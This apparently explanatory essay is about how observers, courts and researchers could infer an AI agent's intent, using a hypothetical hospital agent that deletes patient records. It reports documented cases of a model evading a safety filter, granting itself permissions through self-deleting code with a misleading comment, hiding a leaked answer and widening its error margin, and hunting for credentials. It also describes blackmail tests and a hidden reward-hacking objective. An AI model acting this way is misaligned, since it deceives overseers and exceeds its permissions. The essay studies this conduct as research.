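A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word it processes. Researchers try to identify the concepts these numbers represent. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features, each of which tends to become active in a particular kind of context, such as text about theft. Another, the activation verbaliser, is a language model trained to describe activations in words.

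Anthropic used both tools on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in the model's system card. In one case, which closely resembles continuing after a warning, a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. A feature related to policy violations was active as the model agreed that the filter was right. The model then left the setting out but added a comment telling the user to switch it on when launching the script. Features related to evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote the comment, although the comment mentioned neither.

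The model had evidently registered the warning. But the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate, and Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that this was wrong. When the filter also blocked the workaround, the model wrote a clean script.

In two rarer cases, the model concealed what it had done. In one, it gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have by adding code to a configuration file, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. In a comment, the model gave the innocent reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But the verbaliser described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection", and features related to strategic manipulation were active. The activations are therefore evidence of a motive that the model left out of its comment.

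In the other case, the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing a different problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once it had seen the answer, features related to cheating became strongly active. It submitted the figure without disclosing the leak, and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Someone who saw only its actions might have thought it had planned the whole thing.

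Anthropic warns that the verbaliser can invent details, and gives more weight to concepts that recur in its descriptions. It did not observe these cover-ups in the final version of the model. The cases show that a model can represent an action as a violation while taking it, but they do not show how often this happens.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to find concepts that a model is ready to express but hasn't written. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same word and at later ones, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

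*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>], for *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text, and *h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> is the list at the last layer and position *t*′. Multiplying new activations by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> estimates their usual effect on the final layer. The model's normal output step then turns the result into a ranking of words. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens.

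The lens can show that a model has detected a danger before it replies. In one example, a user mentions taking a dose of Tylenol and says that the pain has gone. At that point in the message, the lens gave "safe" and "safely" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose.

A researcher could apply the lens to the hospital agent as it reads the text file and again just before it deletes the folder, then repeat this with a file stating that three other copies exist. If words like "irreversible" rank highly only when the folder is the only copy, the agent has probably represented the danger. If they rank highly when the agent reads the file but not just before the deletion, it may have lost track of the danger.

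A common objection is that these tools may detect a topic rather than a goal. A feature for data loss could be active because the agent wants to destroy the records, is trying not to, or has just read about data loss. When Anthropic searched training transcripts for worrying features, it tried to rule out the last possibility by discarding cases in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction.

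Gurnee and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. The model had learned that the system scoring its answers had biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, and that it should exploit them secretly. The lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among the model's top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", so the topic of the question can't explain the result. It never did so for a comparable model without the hidden objective. But the training also taught the model about the scoring system, so the words might partly reflect what it believed rather than what it was trying to achieve.

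Finding nothing is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues think a well-practised harmful behaviour might run automatically, without appearing in the lens. If the lens shows no sign of danger before the hospital agent deletes the folder, the agent may have missed the warning, or it may have learned the deletion so thoroughly that it no longer represents the reasons for it.

A concept can also appear in the activations without changing what the model does. In another experiment, the researchers wrote the start of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer so that it chose an option the model had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then ranked highly in the lens, yet the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. So an observer who finds a warning in the hospital agent's activations still has to check whether it affected the agent's decision.

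### Altering what the model represents

Researchers can check this by strengthening or removing a representation and running the model again. Suppose the hospital agent deletes the folder in 40 of 100 runs. If it does so in 90 of 100 after researchers remove its representation of the folder as the only copy, then the agent had processed the warning and was less likely to delete the folder because of it. This is like comparing runs with and without the text file, except that the agent reads the same words each time, so a change in wording can't explain the result.

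Gurnee and colleagues did this with a model's belief that it was being tested. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens gave words such as "leverage" and "threatening", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the representations of "fake", "simulation" and similar words, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

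In the large majority of the altered runs, the model still refused, reasoning that blackmail was wrong. It therefore had at least two reasons to behave well, and an observer who saw only the 180 refusals could not have known that some of them depended on the model recognising a test. But researchers dispute how cleanly such removals isolate a single belief.

Other results show why it isn't enough to find a feature active during a harmful action. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to upload some signed code, but the model lacked the credentials. It searched the machine for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature related to unsafe and risky code was active during the search. When Anthropic strengthened this feature, the model often refused to continue rather than searching more. Weakening it also reduced the searching, because the model no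 longer considered looking in memory and tried ordinary methods instead. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky idea and a negative judgement of it.

Some internal causes may not be motives. Anthropic took real sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that action and let the model continue. Strengthening representations of feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening representations of frustration or of a cautious character had the opposite effect. These changes probably affected whether the model stopped to think, rather than what it wanted. If the hospital agent deleted the folder because nothing prompted it to pause, even perfect knowledge of its activations might reveal no motive for losing the records.

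### Asking the agent afterwards

The hospital administrator could ask the agent why it deleted the folder. It might reply, "I saw the note, but I wanted to finish the job, so I ignored it." The model generates this apparent confession as new text from whatever the harness now sends it. If the harness has discarded the agent's original reasoning, or if the administrator pastes the transcript into a new session, the model has no better access to its earlier motives than any other reader.

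People also explain their actions without remembering the causes. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

A model may have somewhat better access if it is questioned in the same session, because it can still draw on the activations it computes for the earlier text. Gurnee and colleagues inserted a concept directly into a model's activations, and the model reported it 54% of the time. When they disabled the components that best relay such concepts from one word to another, the rate fell to 9%, whereas disabling random components caused no drop. Some reports therefore depend on a model's internal states, but noticing an inserted concept is different from recovering the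 reason for a deletion forty steps earlier.

The researchers also found a link between what a model would say about its conduct and how it behaves. They added questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" to 10,000 unfinished tasks and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with ethical reflections. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the concepts that the training had added largely reversed the improvement. However, the training also taught the model to produce thoughtful reflections on request. If the hospital agent has had similar training, its remorse after the deletion may be very weak evidence of what it was thinking beforehand.

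One way to test a confession is to ask about a warning that never existed. Suppose 100 copies of the agent deleted the folder after reading the warning in the text file, and another 100 deleted it without any such file. The administrator asks all of them why they ignored the warning. If 80 copies in the first group and 75 in the second apologise, the apologies are almost worthless as evidence. If only 5 in the second group apologise, the answers depend on whether there was a warning, but the first group may only be rereading it in the transcript.

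A confession can still suggest what to test next. If the agent says it thought the note was out of date, the administrator can put today's date on the note and see whether a fresh copy of the agent still deletes the folder.

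## The view that intent is assigned by rule, as the law does

A court has to decide whether a defendant meant to do what he did, though it can't restart him from the moment before the crime or read the activity in his brain. It has roughly the same kind of evidence as the hospital administrator: a record of the defendant's actions, the information that had reached him and his explanation. On the fifth view, intent is a standard that people apply to this kind of evidence to settle who should pay, who deserves punishment and which promises are binding.

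Contract law relies least on what anyone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed that he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to think he was serious. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, use the case to argue that findings of legal intent have never simply described a person's state of mind. American statutes even recognise contracts that software makes without human review, and the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent. Criminal courts care more about the defendant's actual state of mind, but they usually infer it from the circumstances.

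### Four grades of fault

The American Law Institute published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. It divides fault into four grades, which also appear in state laws such as New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability*. The table applies them to a human technician who deletes the patients' folder.

| Grade | What the Code requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
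| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | He wants the hospital to lose the records |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | He wants only the space, but believes the text file |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, a gross departure from law-abiding conduct | He suspects that the text file is right and doesn't check |
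| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care | He never opens the text file, although its name is "read before deleting" |

Proof of a higher grade also satisfies any lower one. If an offence requires recklessness and the prosecutor can show that the technician believed the text file, the prosecutor doesn't need to find out whether he also wanted the records gone. The Code uses "intentionally" only for purpose, so oblique intent counts as knowledge.

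A technician can still fall into the second grade if he avoids checking whether the folder is the only copy. If he is aware of a high probability that it is, the Code treats him as knowing it, unless he actually believes that another copy exists. Deleting the folder out of habit can still be an offence if he had the required state of mind, because the Code excludes reflexes and convulsions from voluntary acts but includes habits. An honest mistake can clear him, and if he had good reason to think there was a second copy, he was not even negligent.

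These definitions don't transfer directly to an AI agent, because they require a person to have a "conscious object" or to "consciously" disregard a risk. An observer can substitute functional tests, such as whether the agent registered the warning, but that changes the rule, and the law would have to adopt the new rule before a court could apply it.

### Virtual certainty

English law defines intent differently. In *Regina v. Woollin*, decided by the House of Lords in 1998, a man had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intent if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the jury convicted him of murder.

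The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reduced the conviction to manslaughter. Lord Steyn said the words "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. When a defendant did not aim to cause death or serious injury, a jury may find that he intended it only if it was virtually certain and he realized this. In Lord Steyn's summary, a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result.

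Earlier courts had set the threshold lower. In 1960, the House of Lords ruled that a driver who killed a policeman clinging to his car must be treated as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen, whether or not he actually had. Parliament reversed this in 1967. In 1974, three judges upheld the murder conviction of a woman who had burned down a rival's house and killed the children inside. One required her to have foreseen death or serious injury as highly probable, another as probable, and the third as a serious risk.

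Lord Steyn acknowledged that, under the stricter rule, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team might not be guilty of murder, since he may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn accepted this result because a manslaughter conviction can still bring a life sentence.

Lawyers also dispute whether foresight of a virtual certainty is a form of intention or only evidence of it. In an earlier case, Lord Bridge imagined a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester, only to escape his pursuers. Lord Bridge thought the man clearly intends to go there. Ward and colleagues' definition, which excludes side effects, implies that he doesn't, because any other plane would have served him as well.

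A technician who believes the text file and deletes the folder only to free up space has therefore acted knowingly under the American code. If an English court extended the *Woollin* rule from murder to lost records, he would have intended the loss. American and English courts can thus agree on what he believed and wanted but disagree on whether he intended the loss. Lord Steyn noted that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law.

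### What a warning proves

In law, a warning gives notice, so the person who receives it can no longer claim not to have known. Notice can raise the grade of fault for an action that would otherwise look like an accident. A technician who deletes an unlabelled folder may have been careless or unlucky. If he had read that the folder held the only copy of its files, he either knew what would happen or knowingly took a risk.

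But the warning doesn't show that he wanted the loss. To prove purpose, a prosecutor needs more evidence, such as a grudge against the records department or a search for other copies to destroy. American tort law, which deals with compensation rather than punishment, often doesn't require this evidence. According to an authoritative summary of tort law quoted in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024), the law treats someone who goes ahead knowing that a consequence is substantially certain as if they had desired it.

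Different kinds of warning can prove different things. The text file gives notice of a particular harm, while a standing rule gives notice only that the hospital forbids the act. An automatic message before every deletion gives very weak notice of either the harm or the prohibition.

Notice is also easier to prove than awareness. Server logs may show that the text file reached the agent, but knowledge and recklessness require that the actor was aware of the danger. A court applying them by analogy would therefore need evidence that the agent registered the warning. If compaction had removed the file from the agent's context before the deletion, negligence would be the closest match. The court would then ask whether a reasonable system would have kept the warning, which in effect means judging the people who built the harness.

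### How a company comes to know something

Courts already assign knowledge to entities without minds of their own. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), customer James McDonough went to the same branch 31 times, each time presenting several cheques and leaving with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank had a legal duty to report cash withdrawals of this size but did not.

The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The appeal court approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide their work into small components and shouldn't be able to plead innocence because no single employee had all the information.

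The bank was guilty only if it had also broken the law wilfully. The judge told the jury it could find this if an individual employee had acted wilfully or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was evidence for both. A head teller knew the withdrawals had to be reported but once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff suspected that he was a bookmaker, and internal memos had explained the rules.

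The bank's conduct after a direct warning also counted against it. In August 1984, investigators told the branch manager and head teller that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank could still have reported his last withdrawal on time, but it filed nothing on him until a grand jury subpoena arrived the following year. The court let the jury treat this failure to file as evidence of the bank's attitude before the warning, partly because the bank claimed the failure was a mistake. Similarly, if the hospital agent deletes another patient folder after a nurse objects to the first deletion, the first is less likely to have been a slip. If the second deletion happens in a new session, the inference is weaker than it was for the bank, because the agent may not have the nurse's message.

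Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, argue that *Bank of New England* supports less than people often claim. They are lawyers at a firm that advises companies, and they welcome limits on corporate liability. In their example, one employee certifies to the government that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. A colleague knows about a conflict but not about the certificate. Their combined knowledge shows that the certificate was false, but neither employee lied. Nyquist and colleagues report that courts have generally refused to find intent by combining such "innocent" pieces of knowledge, and that the conviction in *Bank of New England* seems to rest on the head teller. Officials at the US Justice Department also said in 2025 that prosecutors should focus on individual wrongdoing rather than knowledge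 spread across a company.

AI agents can produce the same pattern. Suppose one agent inspects the folders on the hospital server and reads the text file, but reports only the folders' sizes to a second agent, which deletes the largest. If the two agents' knowledge is combined, the system knew it was destroying the only copy. But neither agent chose to do that, and the second received no warning. On Nyquist and colleagues' reading of the cases, this would not be enough to establish intent. It would be different if the developer had made the first agent omit warnings so that the second would finish more tasks, because courts are reluctant to let companies protect themselves by deliberately separating information.

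### Who would answer for an AI agent

Ayres and Balkin assume that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depended on intent, a company could escape it by replacing an employee with a program. They therefore propose that the law presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Ayres and Balkin would also require the people who design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care in cases where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness.

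This rule resembles one for human defendants that Parliament abolished in 1967. Ayres and Balkin answer that the law looks at what people actually thought partly to protect their liberty, since someone who fears an unjust conviction may keep quiet or avoid harmless activities. Current AI programs have no such liberty to protect. But the companies behind them have interests, and a strict standard might discourage useful products. Ayres and Balkin address this by requiring reasonable precautions rather than perfect results. They compare a language model that generates false accusations of crime against a real person to a badly designed product, and would hold its designers liable if they had been negligent.

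Gervais and Nay are more willing to call an agent's conduct intentional, provided the label serves a particular legal purpose and doesn't make the agent a person. They list five factors that support the label: the agent's autonomy, its persistence towards a goal, how far its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is and where it operates. The last two have little to do with what the agent was trying to do. The same deletions would more readily count as intentional on a hospital server than on a hobbyist's computer, because the stakes are higher.

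They support the persistence factor with 50 trials in which an agent had to build a working server program with a login system. The environment kept breaking things, for example by removing software the agent needed or corrupting its configuration. The agent rarely just repeated a failed command, and it never switched to a different objective, even when it gave up.

The trials show that an agent can stick to an assigned task. They are poor evidence of intent to cause harm, because nothing in the task was harmful and nobody warned the agent to stop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with little human steering. Gervais and Nay make better use of the result when they apply it to the people who deploy agents. A company that knows its agents work around obstacles can hardly claim to be surprised when one works around a safeguard.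 If it releases such an agent into a high-risk setting without adequate controls, it may itself be reckless.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that holding humans responsible will not be enough. Agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and they can copy themselves, merge and disappear. If a dozen copies of the hospital agent had shared the work and then shut down, it would be unclear which copy the law should act on. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. Its actions would need a digital certificate, so that anyone could trace them to the corporation and its owners.

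| Proposal | Intent of the AI agent | Who answers for the lost records |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | None in the human sense, but the law presumes it where necessary | The people and companies that designed, supplied or used the agent |
| Gervais and Nay | The law can treat conduct as intentional for a specific purpose | Developers, deployers, integrators and users, according to what each controlled |
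| Arbel and colleagues | Agents have goals of their own, whether or not they are conscious | The A-corp, from its assets, and its owners if they could reasonably have prevented the harm |

One objection to legal personhood, raised by Gervais and Nay, is that it may move blame away from people who still have meaningful control. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that companies, Hindu idols and rivers can all be legal persons, but they have always acted through human officeholders, whom a court can find, question and replace. The A-corp only partly meets this objection because it would have human owners but AI managers. A court could take the owners' money, but it might find nobody who could explain why the agent deleted the folder.

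### Whether a foreseen harm is an intended one

*Woollin* and the tort rule treat some foreseen harms like intended ones. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman explains why foreseen and intended harms differ in practice. He compares two wartime bombers. The first bombs a school to kill the children and terrorise the enemy. The second bombs a weapons factory next door, knowing the explosion will kill the same children.

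Bratman argues that intending a result differs from expecting it in three ways. Someone who intends a result has to work out how to bring it about, so the first bomber has to consider how to kill the children, while the second only has to work out how to destroy the factory. They also have to rule out conflicting plans. If a useful troop movement would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, only the first bomber has a reason to cancel the movement. Finally, the intention guides their further efforts, so only the first bomber would need to try again if the children survived.

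All three tests apply to the hospital agent. An agent that intends the loss would look for ways to make the loss complete. It would reject a quick way to free the space if that also copied the records to tape, and if it later learned that a copy had survived, it would try to delete it. An agent that merely foresees the loss has no reason to do any of this. Observers can check for such behaviour without knowing whether the agent has a mind, although they can rarely do so from a single deletion.

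The distinction also has a long history in ethics. According to the doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. A doctor may give a dying patient a strong painkiller that might shorten his life, but may not kill him to end the pain. The doctrine also requires the good to be important enough to justify the harm. The hospital agent would fail this condition even if the loss were only a side effect, because freeing 200 gigabytes of space does not justify destroying thousands of patients' records.

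Its main difficulty is that people can describe their means very narrowly. Philippa Foot (1967) imagined cavers trapped behind a large man stuck in the only exit. They have a stick of dynamite. They might say they intend only to blow him out of the way, and that his death is a side effect. Foot thought this absurd, because blowing a man to pieces is too close to killing him for the distinction to matter. Philosophers have struggled since to say how close is too close. Jonathan Bennett argued that even the first bomber needs the children only to seem dead until the war is over.

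Someone could likewise argue that the hospital agent intended only to remove a folder, not to lose the records in it. The virtual-certainty rule lets a court avoid this puzzle in the cavers' case, because they knew the dynamite was virtually certain to kill the man, whether they intended his death or only foresaw it. The rule is useful for assigning responsibility, but it ignores the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it, which an observer needs to predict whether the agent would seek out and delete a second copy of the records.

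### The chairman who went ahead

Ordinary judgements of intent don't follow either pattern consistently. Joshua Knobe (2003) asked people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Of those who heard this story, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally.

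Other participants heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman again didn't care about the environment, but this time it benefited. Only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. He had the same aim and foresight in both stories, so neither can explain the gap. Knobe concluded that people's moral view of a side effect influences whether they call it intentional.

Another possible explanation is that someone who is warned of harm has a reason to stop, and going ahead may show something about his priorities that ignoring a benefit doesn't. People may also say "intentionally" because it is the closest available way to blame him. In later surveys, fewer people were willing to say that harming the environment was the chairman's intention, which suggests that people use "intentionally" and "intended" differently in everyday speech.

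The chairman and the hospital agent are in similar situations, since both receive a warning and go ahead for another reason. A reader who concludes from the transcript that the agent destroyed the records intentionally may partly be expressing how bad the loss was. To check this, researchers can give other readers a transcript in which the text file states that deleting the folder will protect patients' privacy. If far fewer of them call that result intentional, the seriousness of the harm is affecting readers' judgement.

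Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer (2021) tested whether people judge machines in the same way. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, they gave 513 participants a story in which a human, a group or a robot knowingly risks causing substantial harm. Participants gave all three fairly similar ratings of wrongness and blame, and ascribed similar mental states to them. Participants could also say that the robot "knew" about the risk only metaphorically, but were generally unwilling to do so.

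The robot received less blame when the harm occurred than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that, once someone had been hurt, participants were wary of letting the responsible humans escape blame. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), they told 347 people about an AI system that risked poisoning others with a new fertiliser, and varied its sophistication. The more sophisticated the system seemed, the more blame participants shifted to it from its user, which gives reason for this worry.

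These experiments were run several years before language model agents were in wide use, and they show how people talk about machines in short stories, not whether any machine knows anything. They suggest that a jury might readily attribute knowledge to the hospital agent after seeing that it had opened the text file. If the agent's fluent explanations make it seem sophisticated, people may blame the hospital less for giving it access to the server.

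### What an imputed intent can predict

Suppose a court presumes that the agent intended the loss because anyone could have foreseen it. It would presume the same of an agent that wanted the records gone, one that accepted the loss, and one that never received the warning because its harness dropped it. These agents would behave differently the next night, so the administrator can't use the court's finding to predict what this agent will do and still needs evidence from altered situations, repeated runs and internal states.

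Defenders of the legal view can accept this, because the rule's main purpose is to give somebody a reason to prevent the next loss. A developer who must pay for foreseeable deletions will probably test for them, whatever their cause. Gervais and Nay compare agents to animals, whose owners can be liable without anyone deciding what the animal intended. The comparison also shows that the law sometimes depends on prediction. An owner can be strictly liable for an animal he knows is dangerous, so a court may have to establish how the animal tends to behave.

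Arbel and colleagues make the stronger claim that legal penalties can change what AI agents themselves do. An A-corp that pays damages has less money for computing power, and without computing power it can't pursue its goals. A competent agent will therefore avoid the harm if the penalty would cost it more than it gains. This works only if the agent has fairly stable goals and takes the penalty into account. An agent that deletes folders out of routine would continue until the money ran out. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to fail in this way and leave better ones behind, but many archives could be lost before that happens.

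Another option is to design agents to obey human laws. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Law-Following AI* because capable agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal for a person. If the hospital's agent reliably refused to destroy records unlawfully, a legal rule would help to predict its behaviour. But the prediction would depend on evidence that the design works, which the rule can't provide.

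The first deletion still puts the hospital on notice that the agent may delete a folder despite a clear warning. If the hospital gives the agent the same access the following night and loses another archive, a court could find the hospital reckless without deciding what the agent was trying to do.

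## Whether behaviour can determine an objective

The hospital administrator still needs to know what the agent was trying to do before deciding whether to run it again tomorrow. The five views disagree first about whether watching the agent could ever be enough to tell. People who think goals are patterns in behaviour expect a long and varied record to reveal the agent's objective, while people who look for motives inside the system expect several objectives to fit any record. Mathematical results from machine learning research mostly support the second group, unless the observer assumes something about how the agent makes decisions.

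### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer usually writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for this. They also found a basic difficulty, which they called degeneracy, in that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

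A constant reward function is the simplest example. Suppose an agent earns *c* at every step whatever it does, and each step into the future counts for a fraction γ of the one before. Its total reward is then always:

*c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − γ)

A constant reward gives every policy the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that further experiments can't exclude this reward. An agent that cares about nothing could behave exactly as an agent with a real objective would.

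Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the second set is just the first shifted and rescaled. The ambiguity is more serious when reward functions fit the observed behaviour equally well but would lead to different behaviour in other situations.

The hospital server provides an example. Let *s* be the value the agent puts on the free space and *l* the value it puts on losing the records, with doing nothing worth zero. If the agent maximises its reward and deletes the folder when it could have done nothing, all we learn is that:

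*s* + *l* ≥ 0

An agent satisfies this condition if it wants the space and slightly regrets the loss (*s* = 10, *l* = −4), if it wants only the loss (*s* = 0, *l* = 10), or if it cares about neither.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour scores furthest above the alternatives. This excludes the constant reward, under which all behaviour scores the same. But it can favour strange objectives when there is little evidence. If neither *s* nor *l* can exceed 10, the deletion scores furthest above the alternatives when both equal 10, so the rule would select a reward function that values losing the records as much as gaining the space.

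### Planners and rewards

So far the observer has assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They describe an agent as a pair, consisting of a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π:

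π = *p*(*R*)

The planner contains all of the agent's skill, forgetfulness and bias. If the hospital agent deleted the folder because it overlooked the text file, the fault was in its planner. If it understood the file and didn't mind losing the records, the cause was its reward function. The administrator wants to know which happened but can observe only the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the agent's full policy, meaning what it would do in every state. This is the best behavioural evidence possible, yet any reward function is compatible with it, because for every reward function there is a planner that produces the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any objective.

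An obvious way to choose between explanations of an agent's behaviour is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. They then construct three absurd pairs of a planner and a reward function that all produce the observed policy.

| Planner | Reward function | The hospital agent, on this reading |
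|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing, and deletes the folder anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in the policy, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in the policy, 0 for any other | Hates what it does, and always does what it hates most |

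These absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit the behaviour. Any planner and reward function that fit can generate the policy, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because a programmer could build each one from it with a few extra lines of code.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function of the true pair produces another rival of about the same complexity. An agent that is good at freeing space is about as simple as one that hates free space but is so bad at avoiding it that it always ends up with more. MacDermott and colleagues' score has a similar limitation with the mouse that always runs away from the cheese.

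If the true pair were simpler than all of these, choosing the simplest pair could still identify it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably more complex, because it has to specify how far each decision falls short of what the agent wanted, and the policy doesn't contain this information. They were writing about people, whose mistakes follow complicated patterns. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

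Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last step is a conjecture. The argument also depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language that describes the true pair in a single character. They therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely. The argument probably extends to language model agents, whose lapses can also be systematic, as when compaction removes a warning.

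The pairs all produce the same policy, but they imply different results if someone alters the agent. Improving its memory, for example, would probably prevent the deletion only if the planner was at fault. This is a response to anyone who thinks goals are patterns and would argue, as with Block's machine, that the choice between pairs makes no practical difference.

### Assuming some rationality

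People constantly judge what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, and call these "normative assumptions". For example, most people assume that someone who fails an exam wasn't trying to fail.

Some assumptions of this kind are easy to accept for the hospital agent. If it writes working commands and recovers from errors, it is hard to believe that it always does the opposite of what would serve its objective, which rules out the agent that hates free space. But the administrator's question depends on whether the agent was paying attention to a text file it had read 80 steps earlier, and an assumption about that is much harder to justify.

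In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how wrong an observer's assumptions can be before they lead to false conclusions. They call the assumed link between an agent's rewards and its behaviour a behavioural model, and doubt that anyone will ever have a completely accurate one for humans. They cite an experimental study in which inaccurate models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

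The results can be catastrophic when the observer is wrong about which options the agent had, according to other work they cite. Suppose the administrator assumes that the hospital agent could have sent a message asking about the folder, but the harness didn't allow it. The deletion will then look like indifference to the records, although the agent's only alternative may have been to abandon the task.

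Skalse and Abate also note that the accuracy an observer needs depends on their purpose. An engineer building a machine to imitate a driver can use a false account of the driver's preferences if it helps the machine drive well, but someone who wants to know the driver's motives needs an accurate one.

### Watching the agent in many environments

Amin and Singh consider an observer who can choose the environments in which the agent acts. If the observer can arrange any consequences for the agent's actions, a few well-chosen environments are enough to identify the reward function, though the observer still cannot determine its units or rule out that it is constant.

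On the hospital server, the administrator could add disposable files that would free the same amount of space. If the agent now deletes those files and leaves the patients' folder alone, then *s* ≥ *s* + *l*, which means that *l* ≤ 0. Together with the earlier inequality, this gives:

*s* ≥ −*l* ≥ 0

Losing the records is not the agent's objective, and the agent gives the space at least as much weight as keeping them. Two choices in different environments ruled out the possibility that its only objective was the loss, which a hundred deletions in the original environment could not have done.

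However, Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally. Without that assumption, no experiment could distinguish the agent with *s* = 10 and *l* = −4 from one with *s* = −10 and *l* = 4 that always picks its worst option. The second agent would also delete the patients' folder in the original environment and the disposable files in the new one, and it would match the first in every other environment. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann say that observing more environments can't solve their problem. The tests that fix an outcome in advance also need an assumption about competence, and Ward and colleagues state one explicitly in their theorem.

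### What a robust agent must have learned

A different reply concerns what an agent must know to behave well. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that still makes good decisions, without further training, when someone changes its environment and tells it about the change. They prove that if an agent can do this for a large enough range of changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, meaning a model of what affects what.

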